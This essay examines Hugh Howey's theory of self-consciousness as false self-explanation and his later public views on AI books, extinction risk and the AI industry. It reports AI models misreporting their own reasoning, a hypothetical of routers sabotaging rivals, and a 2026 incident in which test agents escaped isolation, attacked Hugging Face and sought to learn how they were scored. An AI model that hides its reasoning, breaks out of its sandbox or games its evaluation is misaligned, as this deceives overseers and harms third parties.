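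The third experiment is hard to identify. Howey describes people who read words suggesting warmth, got up to adjust the thermostat, and refused to believe that the words had influenced them. Priming studies like this one have a poor replication record. In the most famous, Bargh and colleagues reported in 1996 that students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Doyen and colleagues repeated the study in 2012 with automatic timing and found the effect only when the experimenters expected it.

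He could have used stronger evidence, such as a 2005 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Other researchers have since found the same effect with different kinds of choice.

People do confabulate, but these experiments cannot show that their explanations are almost always wrong, because the experimenters deliberately hid the real cause. Howey reaches "almost always" partly by counting ordinary answers as errors. He says that people who say they keep eating because the food is delicious are mistaken, and that they really do it because humans evolved when food was scarce. But both explanations are true, because humans evolved to enjoy rich food and that enjoyment leads them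 to keep eating.

### Two similar theories

Long before Howey, Gazzaniga had proposed a similar mechanism called the "interpreter", a system in the left half of the brain that constantly generates explanations for what a person does and feels. He regarded it as useful and did not derive it from theory of mind. In 2010 Miller, Gazzaniga and colleagues asked six patients with fully or partly divided brains to judge people's actions. The patients mostly went by the outcome and ignored what the person had believed, probably because the half of the brain that controls speech was disconnected from regions on the right that help to work out other people's beliefs. If patients like these can still invent reasons for their own behaviour, that ability may not depend on theory of mind in the way Howey supposes.

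The attention schema theory of Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, is closer to the essay. Graziano argues that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, as it does of the body, and uses this model to control attention. The model leaves out the neurons, so people conclude that they have a ghostly inner awareness. He also thinks that people use the same machinery to attribute awareness to others. Graziano and Howey both treat self-consciousness as an inaccurate self-description, but Graziano thinks the description is useful because it is simple. A commenter on SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on building a brain* (2015) asked what was new about this, since anyone trying to build a conscious brain would already know that it had to represent itself.

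Howey argues for purposelessness mostly on the grounds that people have looked for a purpose for thousands of years without finding one. He also offers a possible purpose. He imagines a thief who steals elk meat from the tribe and blames Juan, and says that such liars would leave more descendants. The biologist Robert Trivers has long argued that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. If so, false stories about oneself are useful, and evolution may have favoured them directly.

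### Whether a wrong story is enough

In a comment on the essay, one reader asked how Howey knew that his blueprint was the right one. The reader said that people who lack language or are paralysed are still conscious, and that robots are not conscious even though they already have bodies, language and justifications.

Howey can deal with the first two, because he says that most animals are conscious and applies his blueprint only to *self*-consciousness. He has no good answer about the robots. A printer that reports a paper jam when it has no paper in it has a body, a means of communication and a part that wrongly explains its behaviour. Howey could reply that the printer lacks a theory of mind, but adding one would give it better descriptions of itself and others, and the essay doesn't explain why those descriptions would come with any experience.

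A commenter in MetaFilter's *In Telepathic Society, One Who Can Hide Thoughts Is King* (2017) thought the argument was circular, since you must have had a conscious state before you can attribute one to yourself. The argument avoids this if "hungry" is only the car's label for a pattern of driving, but then the car can call itself hungry without feeling anything. Bennett (2025), in a doctoral thesis on how to build a conscious machine, puts experience at an earlier stage than the ability to communicate about it, and Howey's blueprint covers only the communication. Explaining yourself wrongly is therefore not enough for consciousness, and it is probably not even necessary for self-consciousness. If it were, people who followed Howey's closing advice and learned to understand themselves better would become less self-conscious.

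### Machines that misreport their reasoning

Howey predicted that "almost none" of the AIs people built would become self-conscious, because the false stories would make them worse at their jobs. He assumed engineers would have to build these stories in on purpose. Large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to generate language, turned out to produce them without anyone intending it.

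In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Howey's car misdescribes its own workings in a very similar way. The model had learned from human writing how people explain addition, and it gave that explanation instead of describing its own method.

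Another Anthropic paper of 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers added hints to the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. The models often left out a cause of their answer, which is a milder fault than inventing one.

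Howey was wrong to think a machine that misdescribes itself would be too poor a product to build, but he may still be right about self-consciousness. These models have no separate part that watches the rest, and some of their reports about themselves are accurate. In a third Anthropic study from 2025, Jack Lindsey planted concepts in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.1, and under the best conditions the model detected and named them about 20 percent of the time. The writer Robin Sloan doubts that a chatbot's descriptions of its inner life are worth much. In *Winter Garden*, he argues that models have absorbed a lot of science fiction and are trained to please, so their self-reports become less credible the longer they go on.

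Howey's friend Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argues in The Technium that human-type consciousness requires language, and that this is why people see more signs of it in language models than in AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes. Howey had made a related point about Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He thought it seemed human because it gave its answers in words, one at a time, and was sometimes badly wrong.

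### Routers and liars

In the essay, Howey said he did not accept the arguments of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Sam Harris, who had warned that AI far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. He summed up their position as the view of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, but admitted that this oversimplified "their mostly reasonable concerns". He seems to have been reading *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, when he called it great in a comment under *Humans Need Not Apply*.

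Howey worried about AIs that people build to thwart other AIs. He had started the essay in a week when a North Korean missile exploded seconds after launch, and he connected this with reports that the United States was sabotaging such tests by cyberattack. But he thought AIs could also sabotage each other without hostile intent. For example, an internet router that learns by trial and error to get its owner as much bandwidth as possible might find that knocking a rival company's routers offline helps. The software would then spread this method to every router of the same make. The rival's routers would be developing their own methods, and everyone's connection could end up worse.

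This view is closer to Bostrom's than Howey suggests. Bostrom's central worry is also a machine that does harm while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal, without malice and without needing to be conscious. They differ mainly about scale. Bostrom is concerned with a single system that becomes powerful enough to overrule everyone, whereas Howey pictures many limited systems interfering with each other, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" that briefly wiped out billions of dollars on Wall Street.

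Howey preferred that people build a fleet of cars that share everything they know, never guess, and tell no stories about themselves. Such a fleet would avoid collisions and save energy, but only while every car reported truthfully. He points out that a car could get home sooner by not reporting an empty motorway or by reporting an accident that never happened, and that an ambulance might then go out for nothing.

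## His public statements on AI from 2024 to 2026

When Howey wrote his 2017 essay, few people could hold much of a conversation with a computer. By early 2024 he had a chatbot called Pi on his phone. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Hugh Howey, Author of Silo and Wool* (2024), that he asked it about state capitals and the weather because it was more fun than Google.

### The 2024 interview

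Ferriss asked how AI would change publishing. Howey answered that it could raise a person's worst skill to at least 80 percent of an expert's level. He said his own worst skill was cover design, and that he could now make a nearly professional cover in a day. He was willing to use such covers on books he published himself, though a human artist would design the cover of a deluxe edition of *Wool*.

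This may not reassure cover artists, and the same tools bring a beginner closer to Howey's level as a writer. He accepted that some authors would no longer "have a seat on the bus", but he did not see why a flood of AI books would stop people making a living, because readers could already download more free classics than they could ever finish. AI books compete differently from classics, though, because a publisher can use AI tools to produce new novels that roughly resemble last month's bestseller, in the genres where independent authors earn their money.

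Amazon had limited authors to uploading three books a day since September 2023. Howey thought the company had been fighting such schemes for years. People had copied his books and sold them under new titles, and he knew of someone who had made millions by selling Wikipedia articles as gardening books.

He also expected a crisis when people realised that their own thinking was computation. He said that "our brains are large language models" and that he was having a hard time with this himself. In 2017 he had described the brain as many separate modules, with language only compressing their output.

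Howey called himself an optimist about the medium term but thought it "iffy" whether people would still be here in 200 years. He imagined everyone waking up with a button around their neck that would kill all of humanity, and said somebody would press it within a fraction of a second. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing it, the chance that nobody did would be about 0.03 percent. But if only a thousand people had buttons, the chance of anyone pressing one would be about one in a million. The danger therefore depends mostly on how many people have access. Howey's example was a virus that someone could engineer in a basement.

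Howey suggested that "maybe we should slow down our pace". Ferriss doubted that anyone could still regulate AI worldwide. Howey replied that governments had been fairly good at limiting nuclear weapons, and that AI also depends on scarce chips. He complained that people were buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia instead of asking for regulators.

### Machine-written books

By July 2026 he was much more worried about new writers. In *The End of an Era*, Howey discussed a first novel about Nigerian cartels for which a publisher had agreed to pay $2.4 million. The deal fell through because people suspected that AI had written the book and nobody could adequately prove where the text came from. Howey wrote that either suspicion had cost an honest author a life-changing sum, or professional editors had mistaken AI writing for a person's work and started a bidding war over it.

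Howey says that AI now writes about as well as people do, or at least well enough to cause confusion. His examples support only the second claim. The novel and a winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize had only been suspected of AI use, and his evidence that AI books crowd Amazon's charts is a Reddit thread about "books of nonsense".

A 2025 experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon gives him better support. They asked trained writers and AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, then had readers compare the passages without knowing which were which. Expert readers preferred the human passages when the models were given only instructions and examples. They preferred the AI passages once the researchers had trained a model on an author's complete works, though the experiment didn't test anything as long as a novel.

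Honest new writers will find it hard to prove that they didn't use AI. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human writing would flag the work of 100 in every 10,000 honest authors. Howey feels sorry for beginners who share his love of em dashes and long sentences, because their writing will sound like a bot's. He is safe from suspicion because he published most of his novels before AI writing tools existed.

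He predicts that publishers will accept AI books after a few scandals and eventually build tools to make the prose rougher. He thinks most readers will care as little about who or what wrote a book as they now care about its imprint, and that some will seek out machine-written books, as some chess fans follow a favourite engine. He is drawing on his own career, which he owes to readers who ignored warnings against self-published books. But those readers still got a human author, who talked with them on Facebook. In 2024 he had told Ferriss he was convinced that authors do better the more connected their readers feel to the person behind the work.

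In *Humazon*, a post of 15 August, Howey (2026) recalls his boyhood love of Franklin W. Dixon and Carolyn Keene, who were credited with writing the Hardy Boys and Nancy Drew books. Decades later he learned that neither existed. Edward Stratemeyer, who ran a publishing syndicate, had invented both names and hired uncredited writers to produce the books. Howey has never really forgiven him for hiding this. He expects AI to let publishers do the same on a vast scale, and links to one whose listed authors, he says, are all invented.

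Even so, he sees "nothing wrong" with people reading AI books for the rest of their lives. He also doesn't mind writers using AI, which he compares to fan fiction, where someone else has already built the world and the characters. He himself wants "Humazon", a shop that sells only human work. Failing that, he would like a badge from Amazon or a vetted list from BookBub, a book recommendation service. He proposed "100% Meat-Made!" when a reader suggested a label like the ones for kosher food.

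The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, had already launched a "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. It relies on authors to vouch for their own books, so it offers little protection against those who lie. Howey admits that checking would be very difficult, but he thinks demand would make it profitable. This is compatible with his forecast that most readers won't care, since a minority can keep a shop in business.

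Howey knows that his tolerance of AI books "upsets folks". He replies that snatching an AI book from a reader is like saying that audiobooks aren't real reading or that comics don't count. This is a good reply to people who look down on what others read, but many writers object that AI companies trained their models on books without permission and now sell a substitute. Howey likens reading AI books to reading Tolstoy, since no living author earns anything from either, but Tolstoy did not need living authors' books to write his. By September Howey was himself accusing AI companies of "stealing data".

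### Whether AI is "just math"

In *The AI Bubble Explained*, published six weeks after *Humazon*, Howey (2026) set out to correct four "huge misconceptions" about AI. The first is that an algorithm can never be conscious because it is just mathematics. Proponents of this view say that an algorithm only describes something, just as the formulas for gravity describe it without pulling on anything.

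Much of his reply misses this point. He notes that computers freed people who did calculations for a living to do other work. This shows that mathematics is useful, but it has no bearing on consciousness. He also says that mathematics describes everything in the universe, so zebras and love are mathematics. His opponents can agree that mathematics describes everything, because an equation could describe a zebra perfectly without being one.

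He does better when he compares neurons to the logic gates in a computer chip. A running model is a physical process, with voltages rising and falling, and not just a description of one. His opponents therefore have to explain why voltages in a brain can produce consciousness when voltages in a chip cannot. The philosopher John Searle argued that the biology of the brain does something that no program can do merely by running. The comparison is also loose, because a neuron is more complicated than a logic gate. In 2021 Beniaguev, Segev and London needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron. But a complicated neuron still turns inputs into outputs, so this doesn't defeat Howey's argument.

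He starts his reply by saying that "we don't know how consciousness works". In 2017 he had denied that consciousness was poorly understood and offered a blueprint for building a self-conscious machine. The two positions are compatible if the blueprint explains only how a mind describes itself and leaves open why it feels anything, but he was more confident than that in the 2017 essay. His 2026 position is easier to defend, because not knowing how consciousness works is a good reason to reject the word "never". It is an equally good reason not to assume that language models are conscious.

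### Extinction within ten years

Howey calls the idea that AI will kill everyone within ten years "rubbish". He traces it to a researcher who quit Anthropic and put the chance of it happening soon at 10 percent. He seems to have merged two people. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The newsletter attributes the estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade to Evan Hubinger, head of the company's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems behave as people intend. Hubinger judged current models low-risk, so his concern was about later ones.

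Howey is also rejecting a stronger claim than Hubinger made. Hubinger, who puts the risk a little above 10 percent, still expects humanity to survive the decade.

Howey believes that AI will one day help people destroy themselves, but not for at least fifty years and perhaps a hundred. He expects a human to be responsible, using AI to do more quickly "what humans have been trying to do forever". This repeats his 2024 point about the button. He gives no reason for choosing fifty years, and his own account suggests it could happen sooner. If AI speeds up everyone's work, it may also speed up the work of somebody designing a virus.

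AI systems are improving fast. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures how long a task can take a skilled human before a model's success rate falls to half. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. Most of these tasks involve software, and being good at software doesn't enable a model to make a biological virus. But anyone who promises fifty safe years has to assume that this growth will stop or will not spread to more dangerous work.

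After the resignation, people suspected that something bad was happening inside the AI companies. Howey says the problem is economic. There had also been a security breach in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

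The attack killed nobody and does not show that extinction is near. But no person seems to have planned it, which counts against Howey's claim that "We're the problem, not AI". His own 2017 example, in which internet routers sabotage a rival's routers while pursuing an innocent goal, fits the attack better.

### The calls for a slowdown

Howey attributes AI company heads' calls for a slowdown to financial pressure. In his account, the companies are losing more money than they can afford and want a break, but none dares to stop alone in case a rival is first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He points out that three leading companies released more powerful models after calling for a pause.

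Those releases show that the companies would not stop alone, but an executive who sincerely feared AI might also call for a joint pause and keep competing until one was agreed. Money does not explain why Coxon gave up his job. Even if the executives are being selfish, slowing down might still be wise, as Howey himself had suggested two years earlier.

His claims about the losses are better supported. *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, a blog post that collects press reports, puts OpenAI's loss for the first half of 2025 at about $13.5 billion. It also puts the company's gross margin for that year at about 33 percent, meaning that OpenAI kept about a third of its revenue after paying to run its models but before paying for research. That margin supports Howey's remark that the companies could make money if they sold access to their models and stopped chasing AGI.

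Revenue has grown very quickly since. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion in January 2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion a year, according to the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. This growth doesn't show that the companies are profitable, and others share Howey's worry. In November, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risks and that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected, Reuters reported.

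Howey also says that the models "aren't scaling linearly" and that AGI is therefore late. METR's measurements show growth much faster than linear. He may mean that each improvement takes more resources than the last, which those measurements can't confirm or rule out. Todd's findings partly support Howey, because company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But Todd also found that almost everyone else had underestimated progress.

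His other argument is about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He writes, citing Ars Technica, that they trail the best commercial models by about four months and cost a fifth as much to run. At the pace of progress METR measured, a model four months behind would manage tasks a little less than half as long as the best models can. Many customers would accept that at a fifth of the price. This also complicates his explanation of the slowdown, because a pause that applied only to the leading companies would let their cheaper rivals catch up in four months. The leading companies would benefit only if the pause also covered Chinese developers.

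Howey was too quick to suggest that open-weight models had caught up with closed ones. In September he wrote that a new open-weight model, Pixel Canary, was as good as the best. Two months later the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, second and third.

Howey also expects customers to leave because a home computer costing $5,000 to $10,000 can now do almost unlimited AI work. Whether switching saves them money depends on how much AI they use. Someone who pays $200 a month would take just over four years to recover the cost of a $10,000 computer, even with free electricity. If they could instead use an open-weight model online for a fifth of the price, it would take more than twenty years. The home computer makes sense for the heaviest users, whose bills Howey says can run into hundreds of thousands of dollars.

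### NEO and Automattic

Howey now works on software as well as writing about it. In 2017 he proposed a writing program called NEO, which now has its own page on his website. In an interview for the WordPress.com blog, *Silo Author Hugh Howey on Building Worlds at the Edge of Civilization*, Zander (2026) describes him as "rebuilding the tools he depends on".

Howey had joined the board of Automattic, which owns WordPress.com, two months before the interview. Earlier in September 2026 the previous directors had voted to put the chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, on leave. He took back control 33 hours and 20 minutes later and named a new board. Dina (2026) reported in *Automattic names a new board after failed attempt to oust Mullenweg* that the other new directors were the author Amy Chan and two founders of IRL, a social app that closed after investigators found that nearly all its users were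 bots. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg*, Automattic had been fighting internally for months over an antitrust lawsuit.

Howey probably has little power to overrule Mullenweg, a friend who said in 2024 that he controlled 84 percent of the votes. In *Board Agent*, Mullenweg (2026) predicted that other companies would soon scramble to put great writers on their boards because of the news about AI. He offered to negotiate on behalf of Ted Chiang, Neal Stephenson and other science fiction authors for a 1 percent fee, which he would give to charity.

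The appointment also gives Howey a stake in the industry he criticises. WordPress.com sells AI tools, including a website builder, and would probably gain if models became cheaper. The day after Mullenweg told staff about the new board, Howey published *The AI Bubble Explained*, in which he mocked AI executives for their "religious belief in the singularity", the point at which machines improve faster than people can follow. In his statement about the board, Mullenweg said the world was living through unprecedented change, "possibly a singularity".
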